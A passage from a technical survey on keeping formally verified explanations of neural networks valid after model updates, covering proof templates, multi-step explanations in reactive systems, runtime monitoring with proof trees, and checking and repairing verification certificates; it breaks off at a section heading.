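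The explanation test used a convolutional network and 1,000 images of German road signs. For 930 of them, no query that ended in SAT or a timeout had recorded a conflict, so there was nothing to reuse. Elsaleh and colleagues compared the two methods on the other 70 images.

When its time runs out, the search returns the smallest set of features it has proved sufficient, so the methods were compared by explanation size rather than running time. The average explanation had 844.21 features with reuse and 848.52 without it. The two methods performed similarly for about the first 20 seconds, and the one without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead because it spent no time recording conflicts. After that, the explanations shrank faster with reuse.

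The difference of 4.31 features is about half a percent. If reuse makes no difference on the other 930 images, the average gain over all 1,000 is about 0.3 features. An average of 92 clauses were recorded per image, but they had an effect only 2.3 times, or once for every 40 clauses, compared with once for every 5 in input splitting. The experiment shows that conflict reuse works in a real search for explanations, which the experiments with IVAN and Olive didn't test. But the practical benefit was very small, and the experiment used the same network throughout.

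### Templates

A template records a region of intermediate values instead of a combination of phases. It has one interval for each neuron in a chosen layer and a proof that any values within those intervals lead to the wanted output. For a new query, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer. If they lie inside the template's intervals, the verifier has proved the query and can skip the remaining layers. Otherwise, it continues to the output as usual.

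Two queries can match the same template even if they vary entirely different pixels, as long as both produce similar values at the chosen layer. Neither query has to be narrower than the other.

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first layer computes u = 5x₁ + 5x₂ and v = 5x₁ − 5x₂. The template allows u to range from 0.5 to 3.5 and v from −2 to 1. If a query has x₁ between 0.05 and 0.15 and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25, then u lies between 1 and 2 and v between −1 and 0. Both ranges fit within the template, which proves the query. The same template also proves a query with x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, although the two input regions don't overlap.

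The program FANC builds templates from the original image. It divides the image into squares, and for each square it searches for the largest change to those pixels that the verifier can prove harmless. It then computes the bounds that this change produces at the chosen layer and stores them as a template. It tries only a few sizes of change because finding the largest possible template would take too long.

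Researchers first used templates for related queries about a single network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the computation needed for verification by up to 2.9 times. FANC extends templates to updated networks with the same architecture. An update can move the intermediate values out of the template and change how later layers process them. FANC deals with the first problem by running the new network once on the original image and widening the template to include a small region around the new intermediate values. It deals with the second by proving again that the widened template leads to the right class, and it discards any template for which this proof fails. Verification is therefore sound however much the weights have changed, as it is with IVAN's stored cases.

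Proving a few templates again is worthwhile when there are many queries to match against them. For example, to prove that no change within a 2 × 2 patch can alter a digit's classification, the verifier has to check 729 patch positions. FANC gives no overall speedup for the usual robustness question, in which every pixel may change slightly, because each image has too few queries to make up for the time spent on its templates.

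Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on four networks whose weights they had stored with fewer digits. The median speedup was 1.55 over the same verifier without templates, and the highest was 4.1. On a seven-layer digit network rounded to 8 bits, checking 1,000 random choices of three pixels took 10.4 seconds per image with templates and 41 without. On a network of the same design for CIFAR-10 objects, with the same rounding, both methods took 70.3 seconds. For networks from which they had removed 10 to 90 percent of the weights, the median speedup was 1.48. The times for the individual networks exclude the time spent creating the templates, which happens once, on the original network.

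All four networks had robust training, which makes a network's decisions less sensitive to small changes in the input. Ugare and colleagues left out networks trained in the usual way because verification mostly failed on them even before any update, so operators of such networks can't expect the same results.

### When a template saves time

Das and colleagues give a formula for the speedup from templates on a single network. Let L be the number of layers, k the layer with the template, and ρ the match rate, which is the share of queries that fit a template. Let o be the overhead of creating and comparing templates, as a share of the time for ordinary verification. If every layer takes equally long, the speedup is

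S = 1 / (1 + o − ρ(L − k)/L).

The last term is the work saved, because each match skips the L − k layers after the template. The overhead is o = λm/r + ηm/(Lν), where m is the number of templates, r is the number of queries, ν is the time per layer, and λ and η measure how long it takes to create and compare a template, respectively. More queries therefore reduce the first term, while more templates increase both.

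In a network with seven layers, a template at layer 3 and an overhead of 0.1, each match skips four-sevenths of the work. With a match rate of 50 percent, the speedup is 1/(1.1 − 0.286), or 1.23. With a match rate of 10 percent, it is 0.96, so verification becomes slower. The saving equals the overhead at a match rate of 17.5 percent.

Queries match more often in later layers, but each match then saves less. With the template at layer 5, the match rate needed to break even doubles to 35 percent, and even matching every query gives a speedup of only 1.23.

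### Neurons that stay stable together

Match rates vary greatly between networks, and Das and colleagues attribute much of the variation to which neurons are stable. A neuron is stable in a query if its bounds don't cross zero, so its phase is known. Unstable neurons loosen the bounds in later layers. If a query fits inside a template, every neuron that is unstable in the query is also unstable in the template, because the template's interval for that neuron contains the query's. A template that covers many queries therefore has to include all of their unstable neurons.

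Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each of ten queries makes 20 of them unstable. If all ten queries make the same 20 unstable, a template for all of them can leave the other 180 stable. If each query makes a different 20 unstable, the template has no stable neurons, and the verifier will probably be unable to prove that it leads to the right class. Das and colleagues call neurons jointly stable if they are stable in at least a given share of the queries, and they measure what share of a layer's neurons meet that condition. In this example, 90 percent of the neurons are stable in all ten queries in the first case, and none are in the second.

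They measured this in seven-layer networks trained in six different ways on digits and on CIFAR-10 objects, using 100 images per network. In each query, up to 30 random pixels could take any value. In the first layer, the share of jointly stable neurons usually fell quickly as they required stability in more of the queries, and few queries matched. The share of stable neurons and the number of matching queries were both higher in later layers.

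The training method also made a large difference. Match rates were generally low for networks with standard training and for those trained on deliberately misleading images, but higher for networks whose training included provable bounds. Among the methods that used provable bounds, one gave a match rate of about 80 percent at the second layer of the digit networks and another gave less than 60.

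Joint stability doesn't guarantee a match. In the early layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, many neurons were jointly stable but few queries matched, because the neurons' phases agreed across queries but their intervals didn't line up. Low joint stability across all queries doesn't rule out templates either, since a template that covers most of them can still save time.

### Choosing the layer automatically

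Earlier programs placed templates at hand-picked layers. Das and colleagues tested this fixed policy with one template at each of layers 2 and 3. Their queries came from two programs that check whether changing any three pixels can alter the classification. These programs save time by letting larger groups of pixels vary at once, sometimes 100 or more, so that a single proof covers many sets of three. There were 750,000 queries for each network.

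The test had 48 configurations: six networks for each of two image collections, two ways of computing bounds and two query programs. Fixed templates sped up verification by a factor of up to 1.91, but in 19 configurations they slowed it down by 1 to 14 percent, with an average of about 10 percent.

Their own program, FastCert, first tries one, two and four templates at each candidate layer on 200 sample queries per image. It uses a layer only if the match rate exceeds the break-even rate. If no layer qualifies, it runs the ordinary verifier. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy, and was faster in 46 of the 48 configurations. Where templates couldn't help, the average slowdown fell to 1.6 percent, most of it from these trials.

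Some failures of the fixed policy came from choosing the wrong layer. On one digit network, fixed templates matched 0.5 percent of queries and made verification 9 percent slower. FastCert chose other layers, matched 88.7 percent and sped verification up by a factor of 1.17. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, neither method found any matches. Das and colleagues left two of the six training methods out of this test because the verifier could prove too few of the queries, so a high match rate does not help if the bounds are already too loose.

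### What this means for explanations

The template experiments test robustness and do not compute explanations. Many of their queries let some pixels vary and fix the rest, as sufficiency checks do, but the experiments do not search for a minimal sufficient set.

Templates may work less well for that search than for robustness queries, because the search's regions grow as it frees more features. The last regions are the least likely to fit inside a template, and a template wide enough to contain them may be impossible to prove. Early queries should match a template more often, but the verifier usually answers those quickly anyway.

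An operator who wanted to try templates on explanations could run FastCert's trial on sample queries from the search, since match rates for random pixels may not hold for those queries. The operator would also need to repeat the trial after each update, because the match rate depends on how the network was trained. FANC can prove the old templates again for the new weights, but this doesn't show how many new queries will fit them.

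## Explanations in systems whose state keeps moving

A robot may run the same network for months while its inputs change several times a second. If each proof takes seconds or minutes, there isn't time to prove a new explanation for every input. But these inputs don't change arbitrarily. After a 30-degree turn, a robot's sensors mostly pick up the same walls, shifted to one side. If engineers can write such regularities down as rules, one proof can cover many states for as long as the rules hold. But a change to the rules, for instance when someone fits faster wheels, can remove the basis of the proof, as can an update to the weights.

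### One proof for a region of states

Suppose a in the running example is a battery's charge, which falls by 0.1 at every step, while b happens to stay at 1 and c at 0. The score is still 4a + 2b + c − 3.

| Step | a | Score | Lowest score with a fixed | Minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | {a} |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.6 | {a} |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 | {a} |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.8 | −0.2 | {a, b} |

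At step 4 the model still classifies the state as positive, but the value of a no longer guarantees that classification. The prediction doesn't change until step 9, so for five steps an operator who watches only the prediction couldn't tell that the old explanation is false.

With a fixed at its current value, the lowest possible score is 4a − 3, which is above 0 exactly when a is above 0.75. The operator can therefore prove that {a} is sufficient for the positive class in every state with a > 0.75. The verification query is almost the same as for a single state, except that a can take any value above 0.75. The query lets b and c vary freely and searches for a score of 0 or less, and the result is UNSAT. The witness (0, 0, 0) shows that a is needed in all of these states, so {a} is also minimal throughout the region. While the system runs, the operator only has to check whether a is above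 0.75.

Below that threshold, {a, b} is sufficient as long as 4a + 2b is above 3. With b at 1, this holds until a falls to 0.25. An operator could prepare a short list of such regions, each with its own explanation, and look up the one that contains the current state. With a neural network, the operator can't read the thresholds off the weights and would have to propose a region, run the verifier, and shrink the region whenever the verifier returned a witness or timed out. Wide regions also loosen the bounds, so each query is harder than a query about one state.

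The region proof doesn't depend on how a moves, but knowing the rule for its movement lets us predict how long {a} will last. If a starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per step, {a} will last for exactly three states. Sometimes a rule also shows that the state never leaves the region. Mitsch's *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the standard proof for a program that repeats the same step indefinitely. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step and implies the property of interest.

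Suppose a falls by 0.1 at each step unless it is below 0.9, in which case a charger resets it to 1. Then "a is at least 0.8" is an invariant. It holds at the start, when a is 1, and each step preserves it, because a value of 0.9 or more falls to no less than 0.8 and a lower value returns to 1. Since 0.8 is above 0.75, {a} stays sufficient however long the system runs. Mitsch argues that invariants can themselves serve as explanations, because they summarise why a system stays safe.

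### Explaining a run of several steps

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends sufficient explanations to a series of actions, such as why a robot turned left twice and then drove forward. In these systems, a network N chooses an action in each state, and a transition relation T(s, u, s′) holds if state s′ can follow state s after action u.

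Take a run that visits the states s₁ to sₖ and takes the actions u₁ to uₖ. A k-step explanation is a list of feature sets E₁ to Eₖ, one for each step, such that

for all states z₁ to zₖ: if T(zᵢ, N(zᵢ), zᵢ₊₁) for every i < k, and zᵢ agrees with sᵢ on Eᵢ for every i, then N(zᵢ) = uᵢ for every i.

This is the ordinary definition of sufficiency with the added condition that the alternative states must form a run the rules allow. The condition can make explanations much smaller. In the running example, suppose the classification is the action, and at each step a falls by 0.1 while b and c can take any values. Explaining the four steps separately and joining the results gives ({a}, {a}, {a}, {a, b}), which has five features. But fixing a at 1 in the first state also determines it in the other three, so ({a}, ∅, ∅, {b}) is enough. The joined explanation is always sufficient, because it guarantees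 each action separately, but it isn't always minimal, even if each of its parts is.

One of the paper's two test systems is TurtleBot, a wheeled robot whose network has nine inputs: seven laser distance readings at 30-degree intervals, the angle to the target and the distance to the target. When the robot turns by 30 degrees, six of the seven readings shift by one place, the angle changes by a fixed amount and the distance stays the same. The rules therefore determine eight of the nine inputs from the previous state, and only one laser reading is new.

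### Searching forwards and backwards

The direct way to find a k-step explanation is to link k copies of the network with the transition rules and run the usual search on the combined network. But the verifier must then handle k times as many neurons, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Bassan and colleagues' incremental method needs only one copy of the network for each check. It starts with every feature of every state fixed, then frees what it can one state at a time, in order. At step i, the earlier actions are already guaranteed, and the later ones can't change because their states are still completely fixed. The verifier therefore only has to check the action at step i, using the network and the rules that connect the steps so far. In the running example, the search keeps a fixed in the first state, frees everything in the second and third, and keeps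 b fixed in the fourth.

To find the smallest explanation, they use contrastive examples. A contrastive example is a set of features, possibly from several steps, whose values could change at least one action while all other features stay fixed. Every explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive example, since otherwise the features in that example could still change an action. The smallest set with this property is the smallest explanation, and existing solvers can compute it from a list of contrastive examples.

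The program looks for contrastive examples at one step and then works backwards to see whether an allowed run could produce the change. There are three possible outcomes:

- The change needs no change in earlier states. Lowering b to 0 at step 4 of the running example makes the score −0.2, and nothing in the first three states prevents it.
- The change also requires earlier changes. Lowering a to 0.2 at step 4 flips the classification too, but a can only be that low if it was lower at every step before.
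- No allowed run leads to the change, and the program discards it.

The number of earlier combinations to try can still grow exponentially with the length of the run.

The incremental method's result may not be minimal by Bassan and colleagues' own definition, although they present it as minimal. Suppose a can fall by up to 0.15 per step and never rises. For the first three states, an incremental search that tries to free c, then b, then a in each state returns ({a}, ∅, {a}). It keeps a in the third state because a could otherwise have dropped to 0.7 by then, and with b and c already free the score could fall to −0.2. But if a is 0.8 in the third state, it was at least 0.8 in the first two, so fixing a only in the third state, (∅, ∅, {a}), is already sufficient. The search misses this because, at each step, it doesn't check whether a changed state could still lead to the fixed states after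 it. Its explanations are always sufficient, but they can include a feature that is unnecessary once a feature in a later state is fixed.

### Results on a grid and a robot

The other test system, GridWorld, is a simulated agent that moves around a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles. Its eight inputs are the positions of the agent and the target, plus four obstacle sensors. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for the grid and two layers of 32 for the robot. Bassan and colleagues explained 931 grid runs of up to 14 steps and 647 robot runs of up to 8 steps, with a limit of three hours per step. The table gives the average time, the average number of features in the explanation and the share of runs each method finished.

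| Goal and method | Grid | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, copies of the network | 304 s, 33, 98% | 1,084 s, 6, 91.2% |
| Minimal, incremental | 1 s, 18, 99.7% | 764 s, 6, 97.1% |
| Joined minimal one-step explanations | 1 s, 34, 99.9% | 1 s, 24, 100% |
| Smallest, copies of the network | 405 s, 14, 29.8% | 2,228 s, 6, 27.1% |
| Smallest, incremental | 1,396 s, 7, 17.9% | 637 s, 6, 28.8% |
| Smallest, contrastive examples | 39 s, 7, 99.7% | 267 s, 5, 96.8% |

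On the robot, where the rules determine so much, joining one-step explanations gave four times as many features as the methods that use the rules. On the grid, the direct search returned almost as many features as the joined explanations, even though it uses the rules. It probably freed features in an unlucky order. The incremental method's speed advantage was very large on the grid but modest on the robot.

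Only the search through contrastive examples finished most of the runs when looking for the smallest explanation. The averages cover only finished runs, so the explanation sizes for methods that finished fewer than a third of the runs are not directly comparable with the rest. In one eight-step grid run, five features were enough to guarantee the agent's whole path: some of its location readings at the first step and a single sensor at the sixth.

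Bassan and colleagues also had LIME and SHAP choose the same number of features. Their explanations were often invalid even for one step, and far more often for longer runs. Both methods rank features for each input separately, and such a ranking contains no information about what the rules carry over from one state to the next.

According to the paper, the approach should extend to recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step, but the experiments don't include any. The memory would presumably become part of the state, and the way the network updates it would become part of the rules.

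### Proof trees for what has already happened

Unlike a k-step explanation, which covers every run that the rules allow, a runtime monitor checks only the run that took place. It reads a stream of time-stamped events and determines, for each moment, whether the system met a stated requirement. Ordinary monitors output only "satisfied" or "violated". In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, Lima, Herasimau and colleagues present Explanator2, a monitor that outputs a proof tree with each verdict. Metric temporal logic is a language for requirements with time limits, such as "within 2 seconds".

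Suppose the operator in the running example requires the system to issue a new explanation within 2 seconds whenever a is 0.75 or less. The log records "low" for such a reading and "new" for a new explanation.

| Time | Event | Verdict for this moment | Certain from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | satisfied | 0 |
| 1 | low | satisfied | 3 |
| 3 | new | satisfied | 3 |
| 5 | low | violated | 8 |
| 6 | none | satisfied | 6 |
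| 8 | none | satisfied | 8 |

Moments without a low reading satisfy the requirement at once. The verdict for time 1 must wait for the new explanation at time 3. The violation at time 5 becomes certain only when an entry with a time after 7 arrives. An entry at 7 would not be enough, because several entries can share a time stamp and the next one might still be "new". Explanator2 outputs its verdicts in order, so the verdict for time 6 must wait for the one for time 5, and a single event can release several verdicts together.

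A verdict is final once it is certain, since later events can't change what happened within the time limit. The monitor never has to wait to judge requirements that refer only to the past. A requirement that something happen eventually, with no time limit, could leave the monitor waiting forever, so Lima and colleagues require a limit on how far into the future a formula can refer.

The proof tree for the violation at time 5 has two branches. One records that the log contains "low" at time 5. The other shows that no new explanation arrived in time. It has one leaf for each log entry in the window, showing that "new" is absent at time 5 and at time 6. Anyone with the log can check each leaf by looking up one entry.

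The same verdict may have several valid proofs, and Explanator2 looks for the smallest. In an example from the paper, a condition p must have held ever since some moment, 1 to 2 time units ago, when q and r were both true. Four log entries fall in that window. One proof that the requirement fails is based on r being false in all four, and takes nine steps. A shorter proof takes six steps. It is based on p being false in the third entry, which rules out the first two as starting points, and on q being false in the third and fourth.

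The monitoring algorithm is complicated and its code is unverified. Lima and colleagues therefore wrote a separate checker for the proof trees and proved it correct in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also proved that a valid tree exists for a verdict exactly when the verdict is true.

*A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) provides a checker for a richer language in which events carry data. A requirement can then apply to "every vehicle that reports a fault", with a separate deadline for each one. The checker certifies the output of a newer, unverified monitor called WhyMon. If WhyMon produces a wrong verdict, the checker should reject the accompanying tree.

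These proofs concern only the log, not the network, so every past verdict and its proof tree remain valid when the model is replaced. For the same reason, a proof tree can show that a vehicle failed to brake within 2 seconds of an alarm, but not which inputs led the network to keep driving. A proof also doesn't show that the log is accurate. If a sensor missed a low reading, the checker will still accept a proof that follows correctly from the faulty log.

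### Explanations from a model of the whole system

A network is often just one of several components in a system. When a robot vacuum cleaner skips a room, the reason may be a faulty sensor, a cable across the doorway or the robot's learned map. In *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, Schwammberger proposes deriving explanations from the models that engineers already make when designing a system, such as architecture diagrams and automata (diagrams of states and the transitions between them). An explanation counts as correct if it follows from provably correct models of the system and its environment. For example, an obstacle in the way and an obscured sensor could together explain an emergency stop.

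In Schwammberger's proposal, engineers extract an explanation model, which links each action to its possible reasons, from the system's design. They tailor it to groups such as end users or experts and adapt it while the system runs, for instance when a vacuum cleaner encounters a new kind of obstacle. By Schwammberger's definition, explanations from an adapted model are correct only if the underlying system and environment models remain provably correct, so changing the rules requires new proof work here too. The framework is still conceptual, apart from worked examples for a driving controller and for digital twins (simulated copies of physical systems). Schwammberger lists probabilistic AI components as an open challenge.

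*Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) gives a working algorithm for the narrower question of why a system behaved differently from what another system expected. In one of its cases, the control system of a wind park orders a turbine to operate normally, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead. The park has a simple three-state model of the turbine, while the turbine has a more detailed model of itself and assumptions about its situation, such as wind speed and battery level.

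The algorithm works as follows:

1. Write out both models for k steps as one large formula. Add the turbine's assumptions and the condition that both models agree on what the turbine does.
2. Run a solver. If it finds a solution, the behaviour matches the expectation and there is nothing to explain.
3. If there is no solution, the solver returns a set of conflicting conditions.
4. Remove the turbine assumption with the highest weight from that set, and run the solver again. Repeat until there is a solution.

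The removed assumptions are the explanation, in this case that the wind speed is above the limit. Like a counterfactual explanation, it identifies something that would have had to be different. The definition requires a minimal set, but the algorithm never checks afterwards whether each removal was necessary, so the set it returns may not be minimal.

The weights also affect the explanation. In another case, a traffic controller orders a vehicle to proceed, but the vehicle stops for a pedestrian. The conflict involves two of the vehicle's assumptions, that there is a pedestrian and that vehicles must stop for pedestrians. Removing either assumption would resolve the conflict. Alkhiyami and colleagues' algorithm gives the pedestrian as the explanation, which most people would want, but an engineer who suspects a badly written rule might prefer the rule as the explanation.

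The running time depends mainly on how far ahead the models have to run. For a turbine model with 10 states and 7 steps, the algorithm took 0.22 seconds, but with 31 states and 28 steps it took 72 seconds. Adding vehicles to the traffic case while keeping it at 11 steps increased the time much less, and ten vehicles took 0.6 seconds. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider it infeasible to solve these problems live, and plan to store explanations in advance for the problem situations they expect. The stored explanations would serve much the same purpose as the list of regions in the running example.

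### Starting again from the current state

Preparing explanations in advance requires a model that stays accurate over a long period, which engineers don't always have. Online model checking needs the model to be accurate only for a short time. While the system runs, a program repeatedly sets the model to the state the sensors report and verifies only the near future. Rinast (2015) illustrates the method in *An Online Model-Checking Framework for Timed Automata* with two traffic lights at a crossroads that must never be green together.

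A controller signals two lights over channels whose delays drift unpredictably. Over an unlimited period, a delay could grow so long that one light turns green before the other receives its order to turn red, which violates the safety property. Rinast argues that the delays can't drift that far within the next 200 time units. The program can therefore measure the delays every 100 units and verify the following 200. If a check fails, the previous guarantee still holds for 100 units, which gives the controller time to turn both lights red.

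The method needs a model that engineers can adjust to new measurements, sensors for the quantities that matter, and a verifier that finishes before the previous guarantee expires. In Rinast's first medical case study, a surgeon opens a patient's windpipe with a laser. The laser must not fire when there is too much oxygen in the windpipe, because the tissue could burn, and the patient's blood oxygen must not fall too low while the ventilator is paused. Nobody can predict a patient's breathing accurately for long, so the program updates its model with fresh oxygen readings. A verification step took about 50 milliseconds on average, and the predictions of blood oxygen were off by about 2 percent. These checks estimated the probability of a dangerous state from random simulations, so they were not proofs.

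Rinast's case studies concern safety, but the same idea would work for explanations. Suppose the operator of the running example knows only that a falls by at most 0.1 per step. If the operator measures a at 1, {a} is certain to remain sufficient for two more steps. If a is 0.97 at the next step, {a} is again guaranteed to remain sufficient for two more steps, whereas the original forecast had only one step left.

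### When the model doesn't match the machine

Forecasts, multi-step explanations and online model checking all depend on a model of how the state changes, and the real machine may not follow it. A wheel can slip, or a battery can drain faster in the cold. Mitsch accepts that no model of a physical system, however detailed, matches it completely, so he checks the model against the machine while it runs. The ModelPlex method turns a model into conditions on measured values and proves that the conditions correctly represent the model. If the measurements violate a condition, the machine has departed from the model, and guarantees that rely on the model no longer apply.

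Sensors are imprecise, so the check has to establish whether any run of the model could have produced the readings. Suppose that in the running example the sensor for a is accurate to within 0.01. If a falls by 0.1 per step, the readings should fall by between 0.08 and 0.12. A drop from 1.00 to 0.85 is outside that range. The operator can therefore no longer rely on ({a}, ∅, ∅) for the first three steps, because that explanation infers the later values of a from the first one. The region proof still holds because it doesn't use the rule that a falls by 0.1 per step. A reading of 0.85 means that a is at least 0.84, which is above 0.75. To allow for the sensor's error, the operator should require a reading above 0.76.

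Runtime validation can detect a departure from the rules only after it happens, when the system may already have acted on a false forecast. Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing looser rules. As with input ranges, an explanation that is sufficient under a looser rule is also sufficient under any stricter one. However, looser rules shorten the forecast or require a larger explanation. For example, if *a* can fall by up to 0.15 per step, fixing it at 1 in the first state guarantees only two positive classifications instead of three.

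Rules that are too strict are more dangerous, because they exclude runs that can happen and so make explanations look stronger than they are. In the extreme case, contradictory rules allow no runs. Any claim about "every allowed run" is then true, and even the empty set passes as an explanation. Mitsch lists proofs that succeed for such reasons among the open challenges. Replaying recorded runs through the monitoring conditions would expose contradictory rules immediately, because such rules reject every run.

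## Checking a stored proof against the running version

An operator who stores a proved explanation also has to show that the proof applies to the model in use. Otherwise, a bank could prove an explanation of one model and use another to decide applications. There are two kinds of proof. A proof of truth shows that the explanation is true of a model, for instance that a = 1 guarantees the positive class. A proof of computation shows that a stated procedure, run on a stated model, produced the explanation.

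### Either proof can hold without the other

After the update that lowered the weight of a to 2.8, {a} is no longer sufficient for the input (1, 1, 0). Suppose the bank's stated procedure tries 50 random combinations of b and c while holding a at 1, and reports {a} as sufficient if the model classifies all 50 as positive. The score is −0.2 + 2b + c, which is 0 or less for only 1 percent of the combinations. All 50 tests miss these combinations about 60 percent of the time. The bank could then prove that it followed its procedure on the right model, but the explanation would be false.

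Conversely, {a} is sufficient for the original model, and a verifier can prove this even if an employee guessed {a} without running any procedure. The bank could also give a valid proof of truth for a model it has never used on a customer.

For a sufficient explanation, proving that it is true matters more than proving how it was computed, because it doesn't matter how someone found the feature set. Importance scores such as LIME's don't guarantee anything about the decision, so usually the most anyone can prove is that the bank computed them as stated.

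### Contradictions that anyone can check

Verifiers are large programs that may contain bugs, and most use rounded arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) therefore describes a version of the verifier Marabou that outputs a certificate with every UNSAT result. The certificate contains the tree of cases and, for each leaf, a list of multipliers.

The multipliers come from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, some choice of multipliers combines them into an obvious contradiction. In the running example, an input that violates the claim for {a} would have to satisfy three constraints:

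1 + 2b + c ≤ 0
−b ≤ 0
−c ≤ 0

Multiplying the second inequality by 2 and adding all three gives 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 2, 1), and anyone can check it by hand.

For a network, each leaf of the case tree fixes enough neuron phases for the linear constraints alone to be contradictory. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, write these constraints as A·V = 0 with l ≤ V ≤ u. V lists the inputs, neuron values and outputs, A contains the weights, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds. The certificate for a leaf is a vector w with one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies the equations by w and adds them up, which gives an equation of the form Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0. It then computes the largest value that the left side could have:

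Δ = Σ cᵢuᵢ (over all i with cᵢ > 0) + Σ cᵢlᵢ (over all i with cᵢ < 0).

If Δ is negative, the left side cannot equal 0, so the leaf contains no violation. The checker also confirms that every split in the tree covers both phases of its neuron.

None of this involves searching. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one vector grows only linearly with the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the numbers. The checker can therefore be a small program, like the one for monitor verdicts. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes one written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving them correct. If rounding errors led the verifier to a false UNSAT, the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks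 via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions for the check, so nobody has to trust the solver's arithmetic.

Isac and colleagues point out that verifiers assume the network computes without rounding, but the deployed network does round. A certificate may therefore not hold on the actual hardware, where a score that is barely positive in exact arithmetic could come out as 0.

### Repairing a certificate after retraining

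The weights appear in A, so an operator can test an old certificate on a new model by inserting the new weights and running the checker again. Suppose the weight of b in the running example falls from 2 to 1.9. The first constraint becomes 1 + 1.9b + c ≤ 0, and the old multipliers now give

1 − 0.1b ≤ 0.

The terms in b no longer cancel, but b is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.9 and the contradiction still holds by that margin. In the earlier example from Kern and Teuber, a similar remainder of −0.1x₁ removed the contradiction because x₁ had no upper bound. Verification queries usually restrict every input to an interval, which limits the effect of a small remainder.

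The format with A, l and u tolerates even more changes. It stores a multiplier only for the score's equation, and the checker chooses the upper or lower bound for b after computing the new coefficient. Here the checker uses b ≥ 0, so the margin remains 1.

If the weight of a falls to 2.8 instead, the first constraint becomes −0.2 + 2b + c ≤ 0. Setting b = c = 0 satisfies all three constraints, so no multipliers can produce a contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist exactly when the constraints have no solution.

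Kern and Teuber's project description from 2024 asks whether someone could change a certificate so that it becomes valid for the retrained network. The lemma suggests a way to do it:

1. Insert the new weights, recompute the neuron bounds that depend on them, and check every leaf with its old multipliers.
2. For each leaf that fails, have a linear solver look for new multipliers.
3. If there are none, the solver returns values that satisfy the leaf's constraints. Run the new network on the input they contain. If the network gives an unwanted output, the claim is false. Otherwise, split the leaf into further cases.

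This resembles IVAN's reuse of old case trees, except that leaves whose multipliers still work need no new proof search. The time this would save depends on how many such leaves remain after a typical update, which published experiments don't appear to have measured.

### Smaller certificates have less slack

Certificates can be enormous. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends heavily on the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Most researchers doubt that any method could always keep certificates short.

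However, much of a typical certificate is unnecessary. During the search, Marabou records lemmas, which are tighter bounds it derives from the activation functions. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, so Marabou can tighten an earlier input bound of 7 to 5. Each lemma has its own proof vector, and the original version stores every lemma in case the proof needs it.

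Isac and colleagues work backwards from each leaf instead. They keep the lemmas whose bounds appear in the calculation of Δ, then the lemmas those depend on, and delete the rest. They also delete lemmas that the calculation uses but doesn't need. In their small example, one lemma lowers a neuron's upper bound from 1 to 0, which makes Δ equal to −2. Without the lemma, Δ is −1, which is still negative, so they can delete it.

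The table shows averages before and after minimization, using the version that gives priority to deleting lemmas with many dependencies.

| Networks | Vectors in the proof | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 s | 266 → 288 s |
| Control systems | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 s | 87 → 105 s |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 s | 1,278 → 1,406 s |
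| Wine types | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | 61 → 60 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 s | 0.55 → 0.59 s |
| Text classification | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 15.9 s |

Minimization shrank proofs by 37 to 82 percent and cut checking time by about 30 to 88 percent, but verification took 7 to 20 percent longer on five of the six collections. For the digit network, which has seven layers of 250 neurons, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, so an operator would have saved no time by rechecking an old proof instead of starting again. After minimization, checking took about a quarter of the verification time.

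Minimization also saves memory. The ordinary version solved 123 of the 180 aircraft queries and ran out of its 16 gigabytes on the other 57. When the program traced dependencies but skipped the further deletions, it solved 151 queries and never ran out of memory.

Deleting lemmas uses up slack, which is a disadvantage for an operator who expects updates. In the small example, Δ moved from −2 to −1, so a smaller change in the weights could now push it to 0. But a certificate with fewer lemmas also has fewer steps that an update can break. Isac and colleagues didn't test certificates on updated networks, so it isn't clear which effect is larger. An operator could keep both versions of the certificate, or stop deleting lemmas while some slack remains.

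### Changing the model to fit the proof

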